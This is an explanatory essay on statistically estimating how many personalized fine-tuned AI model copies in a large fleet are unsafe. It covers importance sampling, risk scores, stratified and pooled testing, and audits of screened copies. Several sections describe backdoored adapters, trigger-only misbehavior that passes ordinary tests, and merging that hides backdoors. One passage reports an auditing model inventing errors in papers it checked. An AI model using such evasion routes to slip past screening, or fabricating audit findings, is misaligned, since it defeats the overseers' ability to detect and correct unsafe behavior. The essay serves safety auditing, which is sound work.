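Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The tested model's probability of a harmful response is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all responses. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

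Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average value of h(x)p(x)/q(x) over responses drawn from the proposal. So the tester draws k responses from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Take a model that can give only three responses: a refusal and two different harmful answers. The table shows its probabilities next to those of two possible proposals. The weight is p(x)/q(x).

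| Response | Tested model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.999% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.001% | 80 |

The true probability of harm is 0.1%. Among 1,000 responses from the balanced proposal, about 500 will be harmful. Each harmful response is weighted by 0.002, so the weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.1%. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Sampling directly from the tested model would take about a million responses to be as precise.

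The lopsided proposal is just as likely to give a harmful answer, but nearly all its harmful answers are A. In 99% of samples of 1,000, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, B appears and the estimate jumps to at least 8%. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost every one is badly wrong.

The tester would usually have no warning. When B is absent, every harmful response in the sample has the same small weight, so the estimate looks precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights in a sample cannot prove that the proposal covers every path to a failure. The problem is worse for language models because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token of a 200-token answer is just 5% more likely under the tested model than under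 the proposal, the whole answer has a weight of about 17,000.

### Using deliberately unsafe versions of a model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. To measure how much ordinary tests miss, they first gave five models the 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

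With that many responses, the judge's errors alone could explain much of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would be flagged at least once. The Olmo result is some evidence against this explanation, since 82% of requests had no flags in 10,000 responses. But a judge's errors can differ between models, so the number of requests with at least one confirmed harmful answer would be more convincing.

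Angell and colleagues built their proposals with *activation steering*. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the model's activity while it wrote. This makes harmful answers more likely without any training. They kept the proposals close to the original model by blending the steered and original models' token probabilities, or by letting the steered model write only the opening and the original model finish the answer. They used an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch.

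The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of harmful answers of around 0.01% from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The savings were also larger for rarer behavior in tests of how often models flattered users or made up facts.

The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary responses, so they are a limited check on the estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some estimates for individual requests were below one in a billion, far too low to check with 10,000 responses.

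Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. They sampled from a "proposal", a version of the model with its weights altered by training to make the event more common. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method needed over 800 times less computation on average than ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. With 128 responses per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The experiments show that the statistics can work at these rates, but they used two small models and did not measure harmful behavior, so they do not show that a tester could find every way a large model might cause harm.

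A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the failure rates of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%.

They therefore combined importance sampling with extreme value theory, and accurately forecast the worst cases in 70% of the reworded requests from estimates for the other 30%. This method estimates elicitation probabilities, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed answer instead. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a whole type of request is missing from the 30% used to make the forecast.

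### Other ways to reach rare outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample rare responses without building an unsafe model. The researchers start with one response, cut it off at a random point, and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring changes that bring the response closer to the behavior of interest. After many steps, this process produces responses the model would almost never write on its own. The researchers repeat it with weaker and stronger preferences for the behavior, then combine the results using weights that undo the bias those preferences introduce.

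They tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, measuring how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. Readability changes gradually, which helps the process move in the right direction, but an all-or-nothing failure, such as an AI agent deleting a database, provides no such gradual change. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with probabilities below about one in 100,000, it never reached any of them.

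Splitting also relies on gradual progress. It divides a tiny probability into a series of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a mildly bad response, a tenth of those produce a worse one, and so on, the probability after six steps is one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's weights. They generated the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

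When a search finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is often exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reduced this problem by applying splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. They also note that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for a safety audit. In their tests, splitting usually did better when errors in both directions counted equally, but another method that overestimated could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

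In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average wait is 1/p responses. The waiting time still has a clear meaning when responses depend on one another, as they do when an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt.

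Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least that long. Davidov and colleagues likewise stop testing most prompts before anything unsafe appears. They train a model to predict how long each prompt will take to produce an unsafe response, then use separate prompts to adjust the predictions. Only prompts that were tested for long enough can be used for the adjustment, so they weight each one by the inverse of its chance of being tested that long.

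The result is a lower bound for each new prompt on how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one. A prompt's bound might be 200 responses, for example. The bounds are designed to hold for 90% of prompts, and in a test on Llama 3.2 1B with nearly 100,000 sentence openings and about 30 million responses, they held at close to that rate. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a provider could not assume that the bounds hold for 90% of the prompts with the highest bounds.

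### An untested extension to a fleet

None of these studies compared personalized copies. Even the experiment with system prompts changed only the model's instructions, not its weights. Forecasting the worst copies in a fleet from a sample is therefore an untested extension, and the following example shows only how it would work.

Suppose a provider tests 10,000 copies from a fleet of 10 million and gives each a danger score, which is the probability that it complies with a harmful request picked at random from a fixed set. A copy is unsafe if its score exceeds 10%. No copy in the sample is unsafe, but the fitted line gives a score of 1% for the worst copy in 1,000 and 3% for the worst in 10,000. Extending the line, with scores transformed as in Jones and colleagues, gives a score of 10% for about the worst copy in 350,000. That implies about 29 unsafe copies in the fleet, compared with an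 ordinary 95% upper bound of 3,000 from 10,000 clean tests.

The forecast is a hundred times lower than the bound, and the whole difference depends on an untested assumption about the copies. Even if the assumption were sound, the sixfold average error that Jones and colleagues found for behavior frequency would mean anywhere from 5 to 170 unsafe copies.

The provider would need to give every sampled copy a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, and to base it on enough responses to make it precise. If every copy had a true rate of 1% and the provider scored each on 100 responses, the highest score among 10,000 copies would probably be 6% or 7% by chance alone. The line would then reflect noise in the test instead of differences between copies.

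Importance sampling could provide better scores with less computation. Because a provider has access to all the weights, it could generate one set of harmful responses from an unsafe version of the base model and calculate each copy's probability of generating them, instead of generating new responses for every copy. But a copy that had learned its user's vocabulary might produce the same harmful content in words that the shared set did not include, and its score would be too low. Importance sampling of responses also doesn't make unsafe copies more common in the sample. That would require choosing suspicious copies with a higher probability and weighting the copies themselves.

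The scores would also need a smooth tail, with a continuous range of copies between the safest and the most dangerous, and they may not have one. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the safety score fell only slightly at first and collapsed later. If copies go through that change quickly, a fleet could consist of many copies that almost always refuse and a few that almost never do, with hardly any in between. A line fitted to the safe copies could not then be used to estimate the number of unsafe ones.

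Finally, the sample would have to include every kind of failure. If a faulty training recipe affected only 100 of the 10 million copies, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 90% of the time. Sampling each known recipe and base model separately would help, but only with causes the provider knows about. Copies that someone has deliberately made unsafe could form a separate group that the provider does not know about.

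A provider could test part of the idea on its own fleet by fitting the line to 1,000 copies, forecasting the worst result among another 9,000, and comparing the forecast with the actual result. Repeating this with different random splits would show whether the tail was straight enough over that range. The check would still miss any group too rare to appear among the 10,000 copies, so until someone has tried the method on real fleets, the forecast is better used to decide where to test further than to replace the ordinary bound.

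## Using cheap signals from every copy

A random sample uses nearly all its tests on copies that nobody has reason to suspect. But a provider already has some information about every copy, including its training data, its changed weights and how its user behaves. If the provider can turn this information into a *risk score*, an easy-to-compute number that tends to be higher for unsafe copies, it can focus its thorough tests on the copies with high scores. It could also screen every copy with a test that takes little compute, or test many copies together.

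### What a risk score could measure

One source of signals is the training data. *DataShield* (2026) scores each training example by how far it shifts the model's internal activity toward compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples damaged safety, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones made models safer than before. Guo and colleagues' ranking worked less well, since even the lowest-ranked examples made Llama unsafe. The provider would also have to combine the scores of a user's examples into one number. A total may work better than an average, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment the safety score collapsed only after the weights had drifted for some time.

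Scoring an adapter's weights doesn't require reading anyone's data. An adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix in at most r directions, and a standard calculation gives the strength of each one. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). They expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in fewer directions than ordinary training does. For each adapter, they computed five statistics on each of four matrices in one layer and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters from each of three model families.

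With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate for a model family could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean about 580,000 false alarms in a fleet of 10 million. The backdoors were simple, with only two kinds of trigger. Some of the "clean" adapters were also trained on Alpaca and Dolly, the harmless datasets that undid Llama's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The classifier may therefore have learned to label copies that became unsafe by accident as clean.

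*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in one test group using only the size of the weight changes. Paul (2026) found in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* that size grew with the number of training steps and could not distinguish two different training goals. A score based on size might therefore just flag the users who trained their copies the most.

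Paul's own score also used the shape and direction of the changes. Across 24 adapters, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But when Paul trained a classifier on adapters made harmful by one method and applied it to adapters made by another, it rated all of the second group healthier than any of the first. This is an extreme case, because the second method had left the models unable to write coherent text, but it is still a good reason to recalibrate a score whenever the training method changes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring a model's behavior using the strongest directions of change, which could supply another signal.

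Usage is a weaker guide because it shows what a user asks for, not whether the user's copy would refuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, for example, describes how the company classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, warns customers who repeatedly make high-risk requests, and usually cuts off their access if they continue for seven days. Complaints are also unreliable, because only one person may see a copy's answers, and someone who wanted a harmful answer will not report it.

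The provider could instead give every copy a short automatic test. Testing each copy on ten prompts would take 100 million prompts across the fleet, and would catch only about 10% of copies that misbehave on one prompt in 100.

Because unsafe copies are rare, a ranking should be judged by how many of them it places at the very top. In tests by Egler and colleagues, an agent that could see only the training data ranked a harmful model above a benign one about 85% of the time, compared with 81% when it had every tool. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign models, the agent with every tool caught more than twice as many harmful models as it did with only the training data.

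### Testing suspicious copies first

Suppose that 1,000 copies in the fleet of 10 million are unsafe, and that the provider flags the 100,000 copies with the highest risk scores. If 800 of the unsafe copies are among them, the prevalence in the flagged group is 0.8%, which is 80 times the rate in the fleet. The zero-failure formula then gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008) ≈ 373

Testing about 375 randomly chosen copies from the flagged group gives a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. Sampling from the whole fleet would take about 30,000 tests to give the same chance. Testing every copy in the flagged group would take 1.9 machine-years and would find all 800 unsafe copies there, if the test made no errors.

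This example assumes a better score than anyone has demonstrated, since Egler and colleagues' best audit detected 56.2% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate. A weak score would still help a lot. If the flagged group contained only 231 of the unsafe copies, which matches the detection rate achieved using training data alone, about 1,300 tests would be enough to find one.

Showing that the fleet is safe is harder. If 375 flagged copies all test clean, the provider can conclude that at most about 800 flagged copies are unsafe, but it learns nothing about the other 9.9 million copies. To show that at most 0.01% of those are unsafe, it needs another 30,000 tests, as many as it would have needed without a score.

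To learn what share of its fleet's unsafe copies the score catches, the provider must test copies that the score doesn't flag. Suppose the flagged group contains 800 unsafe copies. If the provider assumes that the score catches 80% of unsafe copies, it will conclude that the fleet contains at most 1,000. But if the score catches only 30%, there could be about 2,700.

### Dividing the tests between groups

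To estimate how many copies are unsafe, the provider can use *stratified sampling*: it divides the fleet into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Let stratum h contain a share W_h of the fleet and have a prevalence of p_h. If n_h tests in that stratum find x_h unsafe copies, the estimate for the whole fleet is

Σ W_h x_h / n_h

and its variance is approximately

Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

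One more test in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the provider could improve the estimate by moving a test there. In the best plan, the reductions are therefore equal, which makes each n_h proportional to

W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It gives more tests to large strata and to strata where test results are less predictable. For a provider with 30,000 tests, it assigns about 5,000 to the flagged group and 25,000 to the rest. The table compares this with other ways to divide the same number of tests.

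| Tests of flagged copies | Tests of other copies | Unsafe copies found, on average | Standard error of the estimate, in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29,700 | 3 | 580 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 40 | 310 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 120 | 370 |
| 29,000 | 1,000 | 232 | 1,400 |

Sampling each group in proportion to its size, as in the first row, is hardly better than ignoring the score. Neyman allocation nearly halves the error, and a simple random sample would need about 105,000 tests to do as well. The allocation in the last row finds the most unsafe copies but gives by far the worst estimate. Its 1,000 tests of unflagged copies would usually find no unsafe copies, and finding just one would add 9,900 to the estimate.

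The formula requires the prevalence in each stratum, which is what the provider is trying to learn. The provider can start with estimates from a previous round or a small pilot. But if a pilot finds no unsafe copies in the unflagged group and the provider enters a prevalence of zero, the formula will assign that group no tests. A fixed minimum number of tests for every stratum prevents this.

Even the best plan leaves much uncertainty about the unflagged group. Its 25,000 tests find no unsafe copies 60% of the time, and when that happens, the 95% upper bound for that group is about 1,200 unsafe copies. A provider concerned with safety should report that bound along with the estimate.

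### Weighting each finding by its chance of selection

The provider does not have to divide the copies into groups. It can give copy i its own selection probability, πᵢ, that rises with the risk score. It then needs to correct for having picked risky copies more often. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, published in 1952, does this by dividing each finding by its chance of selection:

estimated number of unsafe copies = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

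The sum is over the sampled copies, and yᵢ is 1 if copy i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An unsafe copy has probability πᵢ of being sampled and, if sampled, adds 1/πᵢ to the total, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any nonzero selection probabilities.

In the plan with 5,000 tests of flagged copies and 25,000 tests of unflagged ones, each flagged copy has a 5% chance of being tested, so each unsafe one found counts as 20 unsafe copies in the estimate. An unflagged copy has a chance of about 0.25%, so each unsafe one found counts as 396. On average, the tests find 40 unsafe copies in the flagged group, which adds 800 to the estimate, and 0.5 in the unflagged group, which adds about 200.

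A bad risk score does not bias this estimate, but it can make it very imprecise, because an unsafe copy with a low score is rarely sampled but gets an enormous weight when it is. For rare failures, Neyman's rule suggests that the chance of selection should grow only with the square root of the estimated risk. A copy that seems 100 times as likely as another to be unsafe would then be ten times as likely to be tested.

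### How Pinterest measures rare violations

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views on its platform goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year.

Each item that received views that day gets a sampling weight

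w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views and s is a risk score from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect the selection, and the small constant ε gives items with very low scores some chance of being selected. New items without a score usually get the day's median.

To draw the sample in one pass, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, which favors those with large weights. A language model then labels the sampled items using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. The final estimate uses the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which is closely related to the Horvitz–Thompson method and divides each item's views by its chance of selection.

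Adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could usually detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. That rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the reports would have been a poor substitute for the sample.

Pinterest does not disclose its actual violation rates, but detecting changes that small requires at least 500 violations in each day's sample. The best plan for the imagined fleet finds about 40 unsafe copies, so a provider should not expect the same precision. Testing a copy also costs far more than labeling an image.

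Several of Pinterest's precautions would work for a fleet. When the company replaces the model that produces the risk scores, it samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree. It also sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers to check whether the labels are still accurate. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling quality and changes in content often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that more labels will not fix poor labeling.

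As with weighting by views, a provider could weight copies by how many requests they answer, to estimate the share of conversations that involve an unsafe copy. This would reflect total harm better than the share of copies that are unsafe, but it would give little weight to a rarely used copy that could do something very dangerous.

### What providers check in every fine-tuned model

A provider could also run a short test on every copy and block those that fail. OpenAI and Microsoft already describe checks like this for models that their business customers fine-tune.

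According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each model after training in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold, and a model that fails too many examples in any category cannot be deployed. The guide does not give the thresholds, the number of examples or the error rates. It tells customers to run their own evaluations.

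OpenAI is closing this service. Only existing customers can still create fine-tuning jobs, and only until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, along with the models they came from.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models from the GPT-4 era, describes two checks. Before training, the system automatically scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks the model if it produces too much harmful content of any of these types. When a customer pauses training on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Microsoft also evaluates the resulting version of the model before the customer can deploy it.

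Microsoft runs the checks in private workspaces, does not keep the training data, and records only whether each model passed. This protects customers but discards information that could direct further tests, because a model that barely passed has the same record as one that passed easily. Keeping a numerical score for each category would allow stratified sampling without keeping anyone's data.

These checks show that screening every fine-tuned model is practical for a business service, but not how many unsafe models get through. Egler and colleagues made their eight harmful models with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight evaded its defenses at the time. The researchers had chosen attacks that were hard to detect, so this is not an estimate of the usual miss rate.

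### False alarms across a whole fleet

Suppose the provider screens all 10 million copies with a test that has a sensitivity of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 copies are unsafe, the screen flags 562 of them and misses 438. It also flags about 100,000 safe copies, so only one flagged copy in 179 is unsafe. Automatically blocking every flagged copy would take personalized models away from about 100,000 people whose copies are safe.

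The same screen is useful for directing further testing. Thorough ten-minute tests of every copy it flagged would take 1.9 machine-years, compared with 190 for the whole fleet, and could find more than half of the unsafe copies. But each run of the screen would cost $10 million at $1 per copy, which is about what Egler and colleagues paid for their simpler audits.

If the provider gave flagged copies a second test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 316 unsafe copies and about 1,000 safe ones would fail both.

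In practice, the two tests would probably share some errors. Suppose 0.2% of safe copies always trigger the test, perhaps because their users write about diseases or weapons for work, and the other false alarms are random. About 20,600 safe copies would then remain flagged after the second test, instead of 1,000. Clearing them would require a different kind of test or a person who understands the user's work.

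Tests that share errors can also miss the same unsafe copies. If the provider ran two independent tests on every copy and investigated any that failed either, it would catch 81% of the unsafe ones and raise about 200,000 false alarms. But if both tests used ordinary harmful prompts, both would miss a copy that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code.

Combining different kinds of evidence should help find unsafe copies. Paul argues that checks on an adapter's weights and checks on the model's internal activity probably have different blind spots, because the directions they identify are almost unrelated. But both methods identified the training goal perfectly in Paul's experiment, so there were no errors to compare. A better experiment would run two tests on the same set of known unsafe copies and count how many both missed. If each test misses 43.8% of the copies and the errors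 are independent, about 19% should be missed by both. A much higher figure would mean the second test adds little.

### Sampling the copies that passed

To estimate how many unsafe copies the screening missed, the provider can thoroughly test a random sample of the copies that passed. Lawyers who use software to search large document collections call this kind of check an *elusion test* because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search.

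In the example, about 9.9 million copies pass the screen, and 438 of them are unsafe. Suppose the provider tests 30,000 of the copies that passed and finds them all safe. The 95% upper bound on missed unsafe copies is then about 990. If investigators have confirmed all 562 unsafe copies among those flagged, the provider can say with the same 95% confidence that the screen caught at least 562 out of 1,552, or 36%.

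That result would not establish that the screen's sensitivity is 56.2%. The provider would need about 67,500 tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 438 missed copies. The advantage over a laboratory test is that any unsafe copies in the sample come from the real fleet.

The test used on the sample has to be better than the screen, and preferably of a different kind. If the test has the same blind spots as the screen, it will miss the same unsafe copies and make a bad screen look good.

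### Testing many copies at once

In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a way to test every member of a large group with far fewer tests. His example was screening US army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood samples from several recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool. If the result was positive, the laboratory would test each person separately. *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (2026) explains that Dorfman assumed one infected sample was enough to make a pool positive.

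Suppose that a provider could test copies this way, in pools of g. Each pool requires one test, which is 1/g tests per copy. The pool is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ, and every copy in it then needs its own test. The average number of tests per copy is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ ≈ 1/g + gp

Larger pools reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when g is about 1/√p, where it equals about 2√p.

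| Prevalence | Best pool size | Tests as a share of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 6.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.001% | about 320 | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 0.01%, the provider would test 100,000 pools of 100 copies. About 1,000 pools would be positive, and testing each copy in them would take nearly 100,000 more tests. With about 200,000 tests in total, the provider would find all 1,000 unsafe copies, while testing the same number of randomly chosen copies would find about 20. Bounding the prevalence would also take fewer tests with pooling, because 300 clean pools of 100 would provide the same evidence as 30,000 clean copies.

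Dorfman's method is *adaptive*, because the second round of tests depends on the first. *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* (2024) studies non-adaptive designs, in which testers put each item in several random pools and test all the pools at the same time. They clear every item in a negative pool and use the pattern of positive pools to infer which items are defective. Testing all the pools at once could suit a provider that has to decide overnight.

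All of this depends on one unsafe copy being as noticeable in a pool of 100 as it is alone. Pooled blood samples can become too dilute for a test to detect an infection, and this problem may be worse for AI models.

### What a pool of AI models could contain

The simplest pool would be a set of transcripts. The provider would collect answers from 100 copies and ask one AI judge whether any were harmful. This would reduce the judging but not the computing time needed to run the copies, since each would still have to answer the prompts.

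Experiments suggest that a judge may do worse when it has to read a lot at once. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI judge looked for misbehavior in records of AI agents at work. Its rate of timely detection was 71% for records with 3 to 8 steps and 47% for those with 15 to 20. It also did slightly worse when shown every earlier step than when shown only the last five. Each record covered a single agent, so this is only indirect evidence about pools.

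In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in two small batches of papers but 4 of 144 in six larger ones, where it also reported many errors that did not exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

That collapse may have had little to do with batch size, since the small batches contained seven and three papers and the larger ones had eight. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open many of them and then invented its answers. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Whichever is right, their proposed safeguard would work for transcripts. The judge would have to quote each harmful passage, and ordinary software would check that the quotation appears in the named copy's answers, which would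 catch invented findings but not missed ones.

A provider could also pool training data, for example by training one test model on data from 100 users and clearing all 100 copies if the test model stayed safe. This could miss an unsafe copy, because a small amount of dangerous data might have too little effect to notice when mixed with 99 harmless datasets. Giving the pool an average risk score has the same weakness. Using the highest score in the pool would avoid it, but the provider would have to score every user's data first, so pooling would save no work.

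Merging the adapters would be the closest equivalent to mixing blood samples. The provider would average the weight changes from 100 copies and test the resulting model, but averaging would reduce each copy's change to a hundredth of its original strength. Adding the changes at full strength would avoid this dilution, but the combined model might behave unlike any of the 100 copies.

Experiments have shown that averaging models can hide unsafe behavior. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested merging models to remove backdoors. It used BERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One backdoor made the model label reviews negative whenever they contained a certain sentence. It worked 100% of the time in the original model, but only 35% of the time after averaging with one clean model. The success rate of another backdoor, triggered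 by rare words, fell from 100% to 59%.

Arora and colleagues also averaged a clean model with five models that each had a different backdoor. The sentence trigger worked 3.9% of the time in the merged model, while a clean model made the same error 3.8% of the time. A test of the merged model would therefore have missed this backdoor, though some of the others were easier to detect. Merging seems promising for removing backdoors but not for detecting them.

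Pooling can still work when the pools are small. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) studied a system in which 15 participants train a shared image classifier without sharing their data with the server. To find participants who were sabotaging the training, the researchers put the 15 into eight overlapping groups of four. The server received only the merged model from each group and compared the merged models' performance on a small set of test images. An algorithm then used the group results to choose which participants to exclude.

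The group tests gave the wrong result between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of sabotage. When five participants mislabeled horses as deer in one dataset, the overall method still reduced the share of horses that the final model classified as deer from 38% to 5%. The highest error rate came from a set of skin images in which participants had very different data. Some honest participants there harmed the shared model only because their data was unusual. Personalized copies would differ from one another at least as much as these participants did.

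The method also has a privacy advantage, since the server never sees an individual model. But a third of the participants were saboteurs in the hardest case, and the classifiers were much simpler than chat models, so we can infer little from the results about finding one unsafe copy in a pool of 100.

*Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* studies pools that test positive only if they contain at least a certain number of defective items, which is one way to model dilution. If a merged pool of 100 copies looked unsafe only when two or more of its members were unsafe, only about five of the 100,000 pools in the example would test positive, and the provider would find about ten of the 1,000 unsafe copies. The remaining pools, roughly 99,995, would look clean, and the provider might wrongly conclude that every copy in them was safe.

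Before relying on pools, a provider should add a known unsafe copy to each of several hundred pools and count how many of those pools test positive. The known copies should include mildly unsafe ones, because dilution would hide those first. If merging worked reliably only for groups of four, as in Xhemrishi and colleagues' experiments, the provider would need 2.5 million tests to cover the fleet instead of 200,000.

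## Why random sampling misses copies shaped by deliberate adversaries

An *adversarial copy* is one that someone deliberately made unsafe, possibly in a way that lets it pass ordinary tests. That person could be the copy's own user, or an outsider who got harmful material into the documents it learns from. Random sampling gives little protection against a handful of such copies, for four reasons. The attacker may need very few copies, and the test may never trigger the harm. Some copies can also do far more damage than others, while a prevalence figure counts them all equally. Failure rates among ordinary users also poorly predict what an attacker will do.

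### An attacker may need very few copies

Suppose that ten of the 10 million copies are adversarial, and that the provider tests 30,000 random copies with a test that never makes a mistake. Each adversarial copy stays out of the sample with probability 0.997, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about

0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97%

By the finite-fleet formula given earlier, the provider would need about 2.6 million tests for a 95% chance of catching even one.

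Missing the ten adversarial copies matters because somebody intends to use their harmful behavior. If they had become unsafe by accident, missing them would hardly matter. Their prevalence of 0.0001% is a hundred times lower than the bound that 30,000 clean tests support, and most of the ten users would probably never make a harmful request.

If the attacker needs only one working copy, the provider has to catch all ten adversarial copies. Testing half the fleet would catch at least one of them 99.9% of the time, but all ten only 0.1% of the time. A 95% chance of catching all ten would require testing 99.5% of the fleet.

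A provider's odds improve if finding one adversarial copy leads it to the others. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's rules on sampling, notes that auditors who find several errors with a common feature, such as a location or a period of time, may decide to examine every item that shares it. The standard also warns that such errors may be intentional. A provider that found one adversarial copy could similarly test every copy that had learned from the same document or belonged to a related account. But it would first have to find one, and a sample of 30,000 copies gives it a 3% chance of doing so.

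### The test may not trigger the harm

Some adversarial copies misbehave only under conditions that their makers know. If no test prompt meets those conditions, the copy answers every prompt safely and passes. The test's sensitivity to such a copy is close to zero. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of ten adversarial copies at different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | 30,000 copies tested | 300,000 copies tested | Every copy tested |
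|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 26% | 100% |
| 56.2% | 1.7% | 16% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a sensitivity of 0.1%, the provider could use 190 machine-years to test the whole fleet and still have a 99% chance of finding nothing. Sending more prompts to each copy may not help either, because if the original prompts all lack the necessary condition, more prompts of the same kind will lack it too.

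IAASA's audit sampling standard distinguishes *sampling risk* from *non-sampling risk*. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the same procedure would have reached on every item. Non-sampling risk includes using the wrong procedure and failing to recognize an error. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, and the 95% in a confidence bound covers only that risk unless the calculation includes the test's sensitivity to the copies in question.

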